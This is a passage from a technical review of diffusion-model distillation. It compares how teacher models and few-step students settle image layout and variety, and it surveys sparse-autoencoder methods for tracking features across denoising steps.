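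The theory also does not predict which property is settled first, because that depends on the distances between images in the space where the model works. A dataset whose styles differed more than its layouts could reverse the order seen in Stable Diffusion. A prompt also changes the order, since a request for a dog settles the class before sampling starts.

Many properties have no window in the strict sense because they vary continuously. Li and Chen give colour, height and orientation as examples, and point out that an orange car should turn into a red one at lower noise than into a purple one. An object's position is another example. If a dog can stand anywhere along a path, the possible images don't form separate groups, and the dog's position becomes more precise as the noise falls. "Layout" therefore includes both choices that can have windows, such as whether there is a dog, and quantities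 that are settled gradually.

The theory does not cover one-step models, as Li and colleagues acknowledge for consistency models. A one-step model has no intermediate noisy images in which a property could still be undecided. Its layers may settle properties in some order, but the distances that determine a diffusion sampler's windows do not determine that order.

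## What distillation removes and what it keeps

Tinaz and colleagues set one-step models aside because they think these models cannot show how features develop. Their objection combines three claims. First, a single pass leaves no series of activations to compare. Second, distillation may have made the weights unusable at intermediate noise levels, so running the student there would reveal little about ordinary generation. Third, the student makes in one pass the choices that the teacher spreads over many steps. How well each claim holds depends on how the student was trained and how many steps it takes.

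| Student | Activations across steps | Noise levels that training covers | Where the choices fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, from progressive distillation, distribution matching or a discriminator alone | None | One | In the single pass |
| Consistency, MeanFlow and Shortcut models | None in one step, otherwise one set per step | The whole range | In the single pass, or partly in later steps |
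| Four steps, such as SDXL-DMD2 | Four sets | Four | Mostly in the first pass |

The third column describes only how the students were trained. Most start from the teacher's weights, so they may keep some ability to work at other noise levels. A one-step model by definition lacks the series of activations that a multi-step model produces, but finding out what else distillation removes requires experiments. Experiments on distilled versions of SDXL suggest that distillation keeps most of the teacher's concepts but weakens the influence of the starting noise on the image.

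### Controls that transfer between teacher and student

Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, tested whether add-ons made for SDXL still work in its students. Concept sliders turn one attribute, such as age, up or down. Customisation adapters teach a model a new style or subject from a few images. Both kinds change a weight matrix $W$ by a product of two thin matrices,

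$$W' = W + s\,BA,$$

where $s$ sets the strength. Gandikota and Bau trained each add-on on SDXL and added the same $BA$, with no further training, to SDXL Turbo, SDXL-Lightning, SDXL-LCM and SDXL-DMD2. Four different distillation methods produced these students.

The measure of each edit is the percentage change in the image's CLIP score. Across six controls (age, smile, muscular build, a Lego look, watercolour and crayon), the change ranges from 19.7 to 34.6 percent in SDXL and from 14.0 to 39.2 percent in the distilled models. The averages are 29.0 percent for SDXL, 25.3 for DMD2, 26.8 for LCM, 28.9 for Lightning and 29.8 for Turbo. The models differ more on individual controls. The smile control, for example, changes the score by 19.7 percent in SDXL, 14.0 in Lightning and 33.5 in Turbo.

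This is informative because the effect of $BA$ depends on the rest of the network. The matrix $A$ picks out certain directions in a layer's input, and $B$ adds other directions to the layer's output. The same slider can make a face smile in a student only if the student's activations vary along the directions that $A$ picks out and its later layers respond to the directions that $B$ adds much as SDXL's do. Adapters trained on students also worked in SDXL, although the evidence for this consists of example images. Training adapters on LCM proved difficult.

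The CLIP score does not measure whether an edited face is still the same person, or whether the slider acts at the same stage of generation. It would also help to test the same add-ons on ordinary fine-tuned versions of SDXL. If they transferred no better to those models, distillation would disturb concepts no more than other fine-tuning does.

### How soon the image takes shape

Gandikota and Bau decoded the clean-image estimate at every step, a method they call DT-Visualization, to see where variety is lost. They measured how far each estimate is from the finished image with DreamSim, which scores how different two pictures look. Across 10,000 prompts, the students' estimates are close to the final structure after one step, while SDXL needs about 30 percent of its steps to get as close. They conclude that students settle the structure almost immediately, and suggest that this explains why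 the students' outputs are similar.

The comparison partly reflects the training objective. At high noise, an ideal base model returns a blurry average, while training pushes the student's first output towards a finished image. In the two-point example, the base model's first estimate is 0.95 away from $+1$, where the deterministic sampler will end, while a perfect one-step student outputs $+1$ immediately. This gap would appear even if the student reproduced the teacher's images exactly.

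That perfect student would also have all of the teacher's variety, since half of the starting points lead to $+1$ and half to $-1$. Settling an image early reduces variety only if the student also sends too many starting points to the same image. The objective doesn't determine whether a four-step student revises its layout in later steps, but the measurement shows that these students mostly do not, though they could.

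The same caution applies to single images. For a prompt that asked for a dog and a cat on a sofa, SDXL's estimate of the final image showed a cat's face partway through denoising, but the finished image contained only a dog. Gandikota and Bau describe this as the model changing its mind. However, an average over several possible images can show a cat even if the sampler was never certain to produce one.

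### Replacing the first step

The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Gandikota and Bau let SDXL take the first step and SDXL-DMD2 the remaining three. They also tried skipping SDXL-DMD2's first step. FID compares the generated images with 30,000 real photographs, and the Inception score is higher when a classifier labels the images confidently and the labels vary.

| | Steps | FID (lower is better) | Inception score | CLIP score | Seconds per image |
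|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 50 | 12.74 | 24.74 | 31.83 | 9.22 |
| SDXL-DMD2 | 4 | 15.52 | 27.20 | 31.69 | 0.64 |
| SDXL first, then SDXL-DMD2 | 4 | 10.79 | 26.13 | 32.12 | 0.64 |
| SDXL-DMD2 without its first step | 3 | 10.12 | 24.69 | 31.71 | 0.53 |

To measure variety within one prompt, they made 100 images for each of five prompts and averaged the DreamSim distance between pairs. The average is 0.337 for SDXL, 0.264 for the student and 0.350 for the hybrid. The hybrid's images vary more than SDXL's for puppies, futuristic cities and Van Gogh paintings, but slightly less for sunset beaches and people.

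The student and the hybrid differ only in the first step, so that step must cause the difference in their results. The two-point example shows how this could work. Suppose a faulty student wrongly returns $+1$ for $x = -3$ at $\sigma = 10$, but makes no mistakes at lower noise. If it takes the first step, to $\sigma = 1$, the next input is $0.1 \times (-3) + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.6$, and the result is $+1$. If the base model takes that step instead, its estimate is $-0.03$, the next input is about $-0.33$, and the student correctly ends at $-1$. The base model's vague estimate is close to zero, so the next input keeps the sign of the noise, which the student's definite estimate reverses.

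The three-step variant reaches the lowest FID of all without using SDXL, so removing the student's first step seems to be enough to achieve a low FID. This weakens the case that the base model supplies the missing variety. Without its first step, though, the student receives pure noise at a point where its input normally contains some trace of an image, which may be why the variant's Inception and CLIP scores are lower than the hybrid's.

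FID also combines quality and variety across all prompts in one score. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) distinguishes omitting parts of the data set from returning similar pictures for a single prompt, which it calls "per-prompt diversity collapse". A student can return similar pictures for each prompt while omitting little of the data set. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) therefore recommends tracking variety per prompt, FID and recall together. Recall is the share of real images that lie close to some generated image.

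Guidance reduces variety, and the hybrid works best with almost none in SDXL's step. Some of the hybrid's gain, and perhaps all of its lead over SDXL, could therefore come from dropping guidance at high noise rather than from using the base model's weights.

### An independent test on transformers

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, repeated the replacement with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and a four-step student. They used the teacher's own small steps to cover the student's first interval, then ran the student's last three steps unchanged. To measure variety, they made ten images per prompt and computed

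$$1 - \text{average cosine similarity between pairs of images},$$

using features from DINOv3, an image-recognition network. The replacement raised this from 0.214 to 0.312, with gains for 98 of 100 prompts, while the 28-step teacher reaches 0.269. Replacing the first step gives 91 percent of the gain from replacing further steps too.

The student's later steps therefore work on intermediate images made by another model, at least at noise levels they were trained on, but this does not extend to arbitrary levels. More variety than the teacher's is not necessarily an improvement, since errors also make images differ.

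Tang and colleagues then repaired the student itself by freezing all its weights and adding one constant vector to the output of each transformer block during the first step only. They trained these vectors to make the student's first velocity match the teacher's average velocity over the same interval, which is the kind of quantity MeanFlow predicts. The vectors for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium contain 72,192 numbers, equal to 0.0036 percent of the student's parameter count, and training takes about 8,000 prompt-noise pairs.

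| Four-step student of | Variety before | After | Teacher | FID before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.214 | 0.294 | 0.269 | 37.38 | 33.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.236 | 0.328 | 0.283 | 32.51 | 29.30 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.158 | 0.234 | 0.242 | 40.22 | 34.65 |

Two scores that predict human preference fall slightly in all three models. In a student of the video model Wan2.1, the repair closes only 56 percent of the gap to the teacher and reduces motion.

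The vectors are the same for every prompt and every noise, so they contain no information about which image a given noise should produce. Any new sensitivity to the noise must come from the frozen weights. For example, a unit that computes $\tanh(x+5)$ hardly responds to $x$, but adding a constant $-5$ to its input makes it respond strongly again. The success of such a small correction suggests that distillation suppresses the teacher's response to the noise without erasing it from the weights.

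The repair also helps separate the effect of guidance from that of distillation. Its default target uses the same teacher guidance as the original distillation, yet the repaired student's variety is still well above the unrepaired student's. Raising the teacher's guidance from 1 to 10 lowers the repaired student's variety only from 0.313 to 0.287. In this model, then, guidance accounts for some of the lost variety but not most of it. Tang and colleagues did not test U-Nets, so the confound remains for SDXL.

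### Why students lose variety

The training objective is one likely cause of the lost variety. Distribution matching minimises the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, which penalises the student for making images that the teacher would rarely make, but only slightly for omitting images that the teacher does make. If a student omits a tenth of the teacher's images and produces the rest in the right proportions, its divergence is only $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105. In the opposite direction, the divergence would be infinite. The loss is still lowest when the student has the teacher's full variety, but an imperfectly trained student can omit some images with only a small increase in loss.

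Changing the training objective can restore variety in a few-step student, which suggests that the number of steps is not the cause of the loss. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) trains the student's first step to reach an intermediate state taken from the teacher, and uses distribution matching only for the later steps. In tests by Tang and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a four-step student trained this way scores 0.282 for variety, above the teacher's 0.269. Its FID is worse than the ordinary student's, at 43.29 against 37.38, but on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium the method improves both variety and FID.

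*CrossDistill* (2026) uses a similar split, with path matching at high noise and distribution matching at low noise. On points arranged in a two-dimensional spiral, distribution matching alone puts its samples on the spiral but crowds them into a few stretches. Adding path matching at high noise spreads them out. These results agree with the view that the main alternatives in layout arise at high noise, and they show that a student can keep those alternatives while taking few steps.

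### Variety in a single pass

A one-step model's only step can't be replaced or skipped, so *STRIDE* (Yadav, Garg and colleagues, 2026) changes the activations of one-step FLUX-schnell instead. It adds noise with strong broad patterns to early layers, but only along the directions in which the image's activations already vary most. On 2,000 prompts with ten images each, this lowered the average CLIP similarity between images for the same prompt from 0.738 to 0.683. When the noise was not restricted to those directions, the similarity rose from 0.738 to 0.762.

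In Yadav and colleagues' own results, starting a one-step network from noise with strong broad patterns lowers the similarity to 0.661, further than changing the activations does. This conflicts with their suggestion that the network suppresses much of the variation in its input, and with their description of the gain from changing only the starting noise as modest. The advantage of changing activations is that the images stay closer to the prompt and to real photographs.

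*TWIST* (2026) also changes only the starting noise given to SDXL Turbo. One version raises recall from 0.114 to 0.175 and the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct images, from 3.30 to 3.87. Precision, the share of generated images that look like the reference images, falls from 0.577 to 0.537. These models can evidently make more varied images than they do from ordinary starting noise.

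If SDXL Turbo produces few layouts for a given prompt, its activations for that prompt contain little information about other possible layouts. This could affect the features that Surkov and colleagues learned from the model. However, their dictionaries were trained on activations from 1.5 million different prompts, so they would lack a feature for this reason only if hardly any prompt activated it.

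### How much of the network can stay frozen

Little of a diffusion model's network has to change to make it a one-step generator, which shows more directly what the generator takes from the diffusion model. In *Revisiting Diffusion Models*, Zheng and Yang (2025) trained a pretrained U-Net to turn noise into an image in one pass, using only a discriminator and real images. They then repeated the training with parts of the network frozen. The table gives the FID on CIFAR-10, where the original diffusion model scores 1.98 with 35 network evaluations.

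| Layers that training may change | Share of parameters | FID |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1.66 |
| Normalisation, attention projections and skip layers | 14.0% | 1.54 |
| Normalisation and skip layers | 11.9% | 1.60 |
| Normalisation only | 7.9% | 2.51 |

The best result came from freezing the convolutional layers, which hold 85.8 percent of the parameters. Training used 5 million images, though 200,000 were enough for an FID of 4.12. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, the frozen version had an FID of 1.16, compared with 1.42 when all parameters were trained and 2.64 for the original model with 79 evaluations. Zheng and Yang conclude that diffusion training already gives a network most of what one-step generation needs.

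The low FID scores do not prove that the one-step images are better than the teacher's. FID uses a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and the discriminators include such networks too, so the training may favour FID. It is more certain that the filters are retained, but we can infer only a limited amount about features from this. Normalisation layers can strengthen some channels and weaken others, so the same filters can produce quite different activations. Freezing randomly initialised filters and training the rest would show how much the diffusion model's own filters contribute.

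Freezing weights worked badly when Zheng and Yang used consistency distillation instead of a discriminator. They attribute this to the student having to match the teacher image by image. They think a one-pass network and a many-pass network reach different solutions, so imitating the teacher limits the student. But in consistency training the network must also learn to produce a clean image in one step from every noise level, while with a discriminator it must do so from only one. The larger task may need more trainable weights.

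To support their view, they trained versions with two to ten steps and compared their images with those of a one-step student. The FID between each version's images and the student's grows with the number of steps, although each version is about equally close to real images. Because FID compares whole collections, this shows that the distributions differ, but not whether a given noise leads to a different image.

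Their explanation of why the frozen filters suffice rests on spatial frequencies. For two images $x_1$ and $x_2$, they compute

$$\log\bigl(|\mathrm{FFT}(x_1)|+1\bigr) - \log\bigl(|\mathrm{FFT}(x_2)|+1\bigr),$$

where FFT splits an image into patterns of different fineness. Between successive clean-image estimates, coarse patterns strengthen first and finer ones later. Inside the U-Net, the high-resolution blocks change fine patterns more, especially late in denoising. A network whose blocks already handle different frequencies might need only small adjustments to do all of this work in one pass.

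Zheng and Yang call this analysis preliminary. An ideal denoiser would also restore coarse patterns first, and a U-Net's low-resolution blocks cannot represent fine patterns however they are trained. The frequency pattern therefore fits their explanation but would probably appear even if the explanation were wrong. They tested only U-Nets, on images up to 64 pixels wide.

### Comparing teacher and student from the inside

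The usual distillation objectives don't require a student to keep the teacher's activations. Huang and Lim (2026), in *Functional Cross-layer Experts Routing for One-step Diffusion Distillation*, point out that distribution matching constrains only the final output. They divided some layers of a one-step FLUX.2 student into parts, and the network uses only some of these parts for each image patch. On a test of whether images follow their prompts, this student scores 0.822, compared with 0.787 for an undivided student and 0.825 for the 50-step teacher. Its recall is 0.448, compared with 0.422 for the undivided student and 0.458 for the teacher. A differently organised network can therefore produce nearly the same outputs.

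Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Space Distillation*, train small U-Net students with transformer teachers by matching only their predictions, not their layers. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as the teacher, a predicted human-preference score for a Stable Diffusion 1.5 student rises from 5.37 to 9.42. A student can therefore learn from a teacher whose layers have no counterpart in its own network. Where teacher and student do share features, as the transfer of concept sliders suggests, their shared starting weights are a more likely reason than the distillation loss.

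Students may nevertheless keep more than the loss demands. Li, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?*, asked whether distribution matching preserves the teacher's pairing of noise and image, which it does not require. With $\Phi(z)$ for the teacher's image from noise $z$ and $G(z)$ for the student's, they compute

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \Phi(z)-G(z)\rVert^2}{\text{smallest average squared distance under any pairing}} - 1 .$$

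On handwritten digits, $\Delta$ is 0.037, so hardly any other pairing would bring the two sets of images closer together. On a two-dimensional chessboard pattern it is 8.55, because the student rearranges the pairs. The digit students trained without a discriminator or paired examples, and their teachers had not memorised their data. Li, Jones and colleagues conjecture that in high dimensions a student can rearrange images only slightly while keeping their distribution correct. The result may hold only partly for text-to-image students that produce similar pictures from different noises, because they cannot have kept every pair.

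A student and its teacher can also produce similar outputs but respond differently to small changes. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) compares the derivatives of SDXL-Lightning's output with those of SDXL's. In two cases where the outputs differ by similar amounts, the normalised gaps between the derivatives are 1.03 and 182.5. Of 100 prompts, 16 have unusually large gaps. An intervention that works through small changes could therefore affect the student differently from the teacher, even when their unedited images are similar.

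No study seems to have compared the activations of a diffusion teacher and its one-step student block by block on the same prompt and noise. Surkov and colleagues applied dictionaries from SDXL Turbo to SDXL and found that one set of directions describes both models reasonably well. This does not show that the two models use those directions at the same depth when they generate the same image. A direct comparison could also include the teacher's later steps. If the student's deep blocks resembled the teacher's at late steps more than at the first step, the student would be doing some of the teacher's late computations in its single pass. If all the student's blocks most resembled the teacher's at the first step, the sharp image would have to come from a modest change in how the last layers use activations that the teacher already had.

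## Whether a feature keeps its identity through denoising

To compare the early and late steps of a diffusion model, or a teacher with its student, researchers need to know when two features count as the same. Two features might share a direction in activation space, become active on the same kind of content, such as dogs, or change the image in the same way when added. A feature can keep one of these properties during denoising and lose another. If features kept all three, a dictionary learned at one step would work for the whole run, as Surkov and colleagues hold.

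The answer also depends on how the dictionary is built. Tinaz and colleagues train a separate dictionary at each noise level, so only the features' names connect one level to the next. Using a single dictionary for all steps avoids this problem by giving each feature one direction, but this assumes that the direction stays constant rather than showing that it does.

Suppose that the direction for "dog" turns smoothly by 60 degrees during denoising. A fixed feature at an angle $\theta$ to that direction captures $\cos^2\theta$ of the variance along it. One feature at 30 degrees therefore captures at least 75 percent at every step, while the nearer of two features, at 15 and 45 degrees, captures at least 93 percent. Because training rewards accurate reconstruction, a dictionary with enough features will tend to use two. The representation of "dog" will then seem to switch features halfway through,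 even though its direction turned smoothly. If the dictionary has only one feature available for "dog", it will use that feature throughout, and the turn will be hidden.

### Six designs

SAeUron, a method by Cywiński and Deja for removing concepts from images, trains one dictionary on the activations of one block from all denoising steps. The dictionary does not receive the step as an input, as Lei and Yao (2026) point out in *SharedSAE*.

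Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, do supply the step. Before an activation $x$ enters the encoder, they rescale and shift it:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t).$$

A small network computes the two adjustments. It starts from the weights the diffusion transformer uses to rescale its activations at each noise level. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies a similar adjustment to transcoders for FLUX-schnell. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from that layer's input.

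*TA-SAE* (2026) describes a single dictionary that learns how persistent each feature should be. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, by Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, presents ReSAE, which encodes a whole trajectory at once. Lei and Yao's SharedSAE uses one dictionary for all 50 steps and four blocks of SDXL.

| Design | Example | Where researchers applied it | How the step enters | What links a feature at two steps |
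|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary per step | Tinaz and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4, three blocks | Separate training at three noise levels | Similar names, matched afterwards |
| Pooled | SAeUron | One block at a time | It does not | One direction and one activation rule |
| Timestep-conditioned | TIDE, by Huang and colleagues | PixArt-α, one dictionary per layer | Rescales and shifts the encoder's input | One direction, with a rule that varies by step |
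| Persistence-regularised | *TA-SAE* | FLUX.1-dev, block 18 | Penalises changes in persistent features between neighbouring steps | One dictionary and a learned persistence for each feature |
| Whole trajectory | ReSAE, by Yeung and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 bottleneck, DiT-XL/2 block 14 | The encoder reads several steps together | One strength for the whole run and a direction for each step |
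| Shared across blocks and steps | SharedSAE, by Lei and Yao | SDXL, four blocks | Adds a constant to each feature that varies by step and block | One direction at every block and step |

### What a dictionary gains from knowing the step

The scale and average of activations differ between noise levels, so a dictionary conditioned on the timestep should reconstruct them better. Huang and colleagues trained dictionaries for all 28 layers of PixArt-α, a text-to-image diffusion transformer. On held-out prompts, conditioning on the timestep lowered the mean squared error from 0.0126 to 0.0102, but the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions rose only from 0.962 to 0.964.

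They also replaced the model's own activations with the reconstructions during generation. In the default setting, FID rose from 7.30 to 7.45 with TIDE and to 7.93 with an ordinary sparse autoencoder. In SDXL and FLUX-dev, TIDE again raised FID less than the ordinary autoencoder did. At block 27 of PixArt-α, however, the ordinary autoencoder raised it by 0.04 and TIDE by 0.34, so conditioning does not help everywhere.

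A TIDE dictionary has 73,728 features by default. With 5 percent of them active, about 3,700 features contribute to each activation, compared with at most 160 in the dictionaries of Surkov and colleagues. Good reconstruction with so many active features is weak evidence that each one has its own meaning. Huang and colleagues show features for "near", "far", "shadow" and an eagle's beak, but they did not test whether these features mean the same thing at different steps.

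The earlier version of the paper, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues' *TIDE* (2025), comes closer to the question. Its loss includes the term

$$\lambda\,\lVert F_t - F_{t+1}\rVert^2,$$

which penalises change from one step to the next. Even so, Huang and colleagues saw an abrupt change in their measures of feature activation at the step where contours form in the image. The penalty works against such jumps, so it probably did not cause this one. But they give neither the size of the jump nor the number of images in which it occurs.

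*DifFRACT* distinguishes a feature's trigger from its effect. The fully connected layers it studies have no timestep input, so the noise level reaches them only through the inputs they do receive, whose distribution shifts during denoising. Each layer therefore gives the same output for the same input at every step. The steps differ in how often a given input occurs and in what the rest of the network does with the output.

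### Temporal absorption and splitting

*TA-SAE* defines two ways a feature can stop representing the same concept during denoising. In temporal absorption, a feature reconstructs activations well but changes its meaning. It might respond to the outline of a dog early and to brown fur later. In temporal splitting, one concept moves between features, so that one represents dogs early and another represents them late. The turning direction in the example above would cause splitting.

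Explained variance can't detect absorption or splitting, and both can mislead a researcher who follows a single feature. The feature's strength may stay constant under absorption even though the concept it stood for disappears. If the feature splits, its strength may fall to zero while the model still represents the concept just as clearly.

*TA-SAE* addresses both with a learned persistence coefficient for each feature. Training pushes features with high persistence to remain stable between neighbouring steps and leaves the others free to capture computations specific to one stage. This seems better than assuming that every feature should change smoothly. A feature that represents a dog's position may remain relevant to the end, while one that helps remove heavy noise should switch off once that noise is gone.

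On activations from block 18 of FLUX.1-dev, *TA-SAE* reports less absorption and splitting and more stable meanings, with reconstruction about as good as that of a standard sparse autoencoder. This suggests that at least some apparent changes in a feature's identity come from the dictionary, since another dictionary can describe the same activations about equally well without those changes. It does not show that the stable description is closer to how the model works, because the training penalty favours a stable dictionary among those that reconstruct equally well, whether or not the network uses its features as units.

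### Training on what the previous step does not predict

Much of each activation carries over from the previous step, so a dictionary trained on whole trajectories would use most of its features to represent this repeated content. Yeung and colleagues therefore remove the part of each activation that a linear map can predict from the previous one, and train the dictionary on what is left.

They generated 50,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and recorded what the bottleneck's cross-attention layer added at six of the 50 steps, about ten steps apart. Let $a_i$ be the activation at the $i$-th of these six steps, after scaling each step to the same spread. For every transition and each of the 64 positions in the bottleneck, they fitted a matrix $W_i$ and an offset $b_i$ by minimising

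$$\sum \lVert a_i - W_i a_{i-1} - b_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W_i\rVert^2 .$$

The second term discourages large weights. The unpredicted part, or residual, is

$$r_i = a_i - W_i a_{i-1} - b_i .$$

Predicting that activations stay the same between two chosen steps already explains 57 percent of the variance at the later step, and the fitted maps explain 67 percent. ReSAE represents each trajectory by its first activation and five residuals, $(a_0, r_1, \dots, r_5)$. One sparse autoencoder encodes all 7,680 numbers in this list, using an average of 50 of its 3,840 features. Each feature therefore has a single strength at a given position for the entire run, rather than one per step.

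The list contains exactly the same information as the original activations, because anyone who knows $a_0$, the residuals and the maps can rebuild every $a_i$. Training on it changes only how errors count. If $e_i$ is the error in the reconstructed activation at step $i$, subtracting the formula for the reconstructed residual from the formula for the true one gives

$$r_i - \hat r_i = e_i - W_i e_{i-1}.$$

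Apart from a rescaling of each residual, the training loss is therefore

$$\lVert e_0\rVert^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\lVert e_i - W_i e_{i-1}\rVert^2 .$$

An error that carries over unchanged from the previous step adds nothing further to the loss. A dictionary trained on the original activations minimises $\sum_i \lVert e_i\rVert^2$ instead, so the same error adds to its loss at every later step.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose each activation is 0.8 times the previous one plus something new. If content of size 1 enters at the first of the five transitions, its values at the five later steps are 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41. Leaving this content out adds about 2.5 to the ordinary loss, the sum of the squares of these values, while leaving out the same amount at the last transition adds only 1. The ordinary loss therefore gives more weight to content that arrives early and lasts. In the residuals,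 the early content appears only once, as a 1 at the first transition, so either omission adds 1 to the residual loss.

To turn a feature back into directions in activation space, Yeung and colleagues let the linear maps carry it forward. If $u_i$ is the feature's part at transition $i$, its direction at each step is

$$\phi_i = W_i\,\phi_{i-1} + u_i ,$$

starting from its part in the first activation. The direction may thus change at every step while the feature remains the same by definition. This is quite different from the identity that a pooled dictionary assumes, where the direction stays fixed and the strength varies.

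### When the features act

For each feature, Yeung and colleagues measured how much its direction changes at each transition beyond what the linear maps predict. For 64 percent of ReSAE's features, at least three fifths of the total squared change occurs at a single transition, compared with 4 percent of features in a dictionary of the same size trained on the original trajectories. Features whose change peaks at one of the last two transitions make up 21 percent of ReSAE's dictionary and 3 percent of the other dictionary.

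Part of this contrast comes from the measure, which uses the same residuals that ReSAE trains on. When the researchers instead took the difference between a feature's directions at neighbouring steps, without the linear maps, the shares were 59 and 37 percent, a much smaller gap than 64 and 4 percent.

Late features are also hard to interpret. Yeung and colleagues picked eight by a fixed rule and looked at the six images that activated each one most. Only one feature's six images all showed the same object, necklaces on display busts. One early feature responds to pictures with a woman as the main subject, and one from the middle responds to house fronts with a lawn or driveway. Late features may represent texture or other detail that an object's name does not capture, or they may have no simple meaning.

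ReSAE's focus on change makes it worse at reconstructing activations. It explains 0.47 of their variance, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary trajectory dictionary, though it explains more of the variance in the residuals, 0.31 against 0.18. Its figure for activations is lower partly because it rebuilds a trajectory from the start, so an early error carries into later steps. When both methods receive the true previous activation and the same linear maps, ReSAE explains 0.76 of the variance at the later steps and the ordinary dictionary explains 0.72.

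### Dating a change of prompt

When a dictionary places features at particular transitions, that timing could be an artifact of the dictionary. To check for this, Yeung and colleagues introduced a change at a known time. They took 290 pairs of prompts from RIEBench, including one that replaces a cat with a tiger. For each pair, they generated an image from the first prompt in 50 steps, then did four more runs from the same noise, switching to the second prompt at step 9, 19, 29 or 39.

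They encoded the original run and each switched run, subtracted one code from the other and averaged the difference over the edited object. They then used a linear classifier to predict from this difference when the switch took place. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

| | ReSAE | Whole trajectory, without residuals | Per-step, trained on residuals | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
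| Switch dated correctly, all features | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Switch dated correctly, five features | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Explained variance, activations | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Explained variance, residuals | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The per-step dictionaries do best because each of their features belongs to one step, so knowing which features changed is enough to identify the step. However, they cannot follow a feature from one step to the next. Unlike the dictionaries of Tinaz and colleagues, they were trained on residuals, so the 0.63 is not a result for the earlier design. With only five features, chosen for how much they reveal about timing, ReSAE does about as well as the per-step dictionaries.

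An early switch changes the image more than a late one, so the size of the difference alone helps reveal when the switch happened. When Yeung and colleagues removed this cue by scaling every difference to the same length, ReSAE's accuracy rose to 0.54 and the ordinary trajectory dictionary's fell to 0.27. A classifier that used the scaled activation residuals reached 0.60, so ReSAE's sparse code keeps most of the information about timing. However, its advantage depends on the dictionary's size. With 15,360 features instead of 3,840, the two trajectory dictionaries score 0.35 and 0.33 when the classifier uses all the features, a difference within the margin of error.

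The second version of the test needs no classifier. Yeung and colleagues took the five features whose strengths changed most and added up their time profiles:

$$E_i = \sum_k |\Delta h_k|\,\rho_{k,i}.$$

Here $\Delta h_k$ is the change in the strength of feature $k$, and $\rho_{k,i}$ measures how much that feature acts at transition $i$. The estimated time of the prompt switch is the first transition at which $E_i$ reaches half its maximum. With ReSAE, this estimate is correct in 60 percent of cases. The ordinary trajectory dictionary places 98 to 99 percent of all switches at the first transition, where most of its features act. A quarter of the switches occurred there, so its accuracy is 25 percent. In a control that used the second prompt from the beginning, the ReSAE estimate was the first transition in 260 of 290 cases.

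The 60 percent figure depends heavily on the choices made in the analysis. The analysis that Yeung and colleagues had specified in advance used the five features from the classifier, weighted by their contribution to its prediction, and was right in 34 to 36 percent of cases, depending on how one reads the date from the profile. With the five most changed features but without the linear maps in the time profiles, the figure is 46 percent. All of these figures are above chance, so the result probably isn't an accident of the analysis.

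Switches at step 39 hardly alter the finished picture. The 90th percentile of LPIPS in the edited region is only 0.04, compared with 0.63 for switches at step 9. The activations evidently still change with the prompt after it has lost most of its influence on the image. A late change in a feature therefore need not mean that the image's content is still changing.

The test also does not show that features keep their meaning. It was not possible to tell from five features what kind of edit the new prompt had asked for, such as a change of object, colour or style. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows when and where a feature changes but does not establish its meaning or causal role.

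### The same test in a transformer

To see whether the result depends on the U-Net, Yeung and colleagues applied ReSAE to DiT-XL/2, which generates images from ImageNet class labels. They switched the label at one of three known steps, so guessing the step would be right a third of the time, and compared ReSAE with a timestep-conditioned dictionary in the style of TIDE. In the comparison they had specified in advance, which used five features, ReSAE identified the correct step for 62 percent of the switches and the other dictionary for 54 percent. With all features, the figures were 80 and 51 percent.

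In this model, however, most of the information about timing is in the size of the change. A classifier given only the length of the difference between the codes is right about 85 percent of the time for ReSAE and 90 percent for the TIDE-style dictionary. The TIDE-style dictionary scores only 51 percent with all its features because a linear classifier cannot compute that length from the separate feature strengths. With size removed and only five features, the two dictionaries perform equally well. The experiment shows that ReSAE works in a transformer, but it is weaker evidence that conditioning on the timestep loses information about when changes occur.

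Dating features more accurately also did little to improve editing. On RIEBench, Yeung and colleagues adjusted every method to change the image by the same amount and measured how far the result moved towards the new prompt. At the milder setting, ReSAE scored 0.184, a dictionary trained only on the first of the six steps and reused at all of them scored 0.135, and adding plain activation differences scored 0.139. These gaps are within the margin of error.

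### Features that move between blocks

A concept might also seem to disappear because it has moved to a part of the network that the dictionary does not cover. Lei and Yao therefore trained SharedSAE on the same four blocks of SDXL that Surkov and colleagues selected in SDXL Turbo. It has 10,240 features, of which 20 are active at a time. For an activation $x$ from block $b$ at timestep $t$, leaving out fixed offsets, the code is

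$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\Bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(E(A_b(x)) + \phi(t) + \phi(b,t)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

$E$ is the shared encoder, and $A_b$ is a small adjustment for each block that brings the blocks' activations into a common form. The two $\phi$ terms add a constant to every feature. One depends only on the timestep, and the other depends on both the timestep and the block. An extra loss pulls the average codes of the other three blocks towards the bottleneck's average code.

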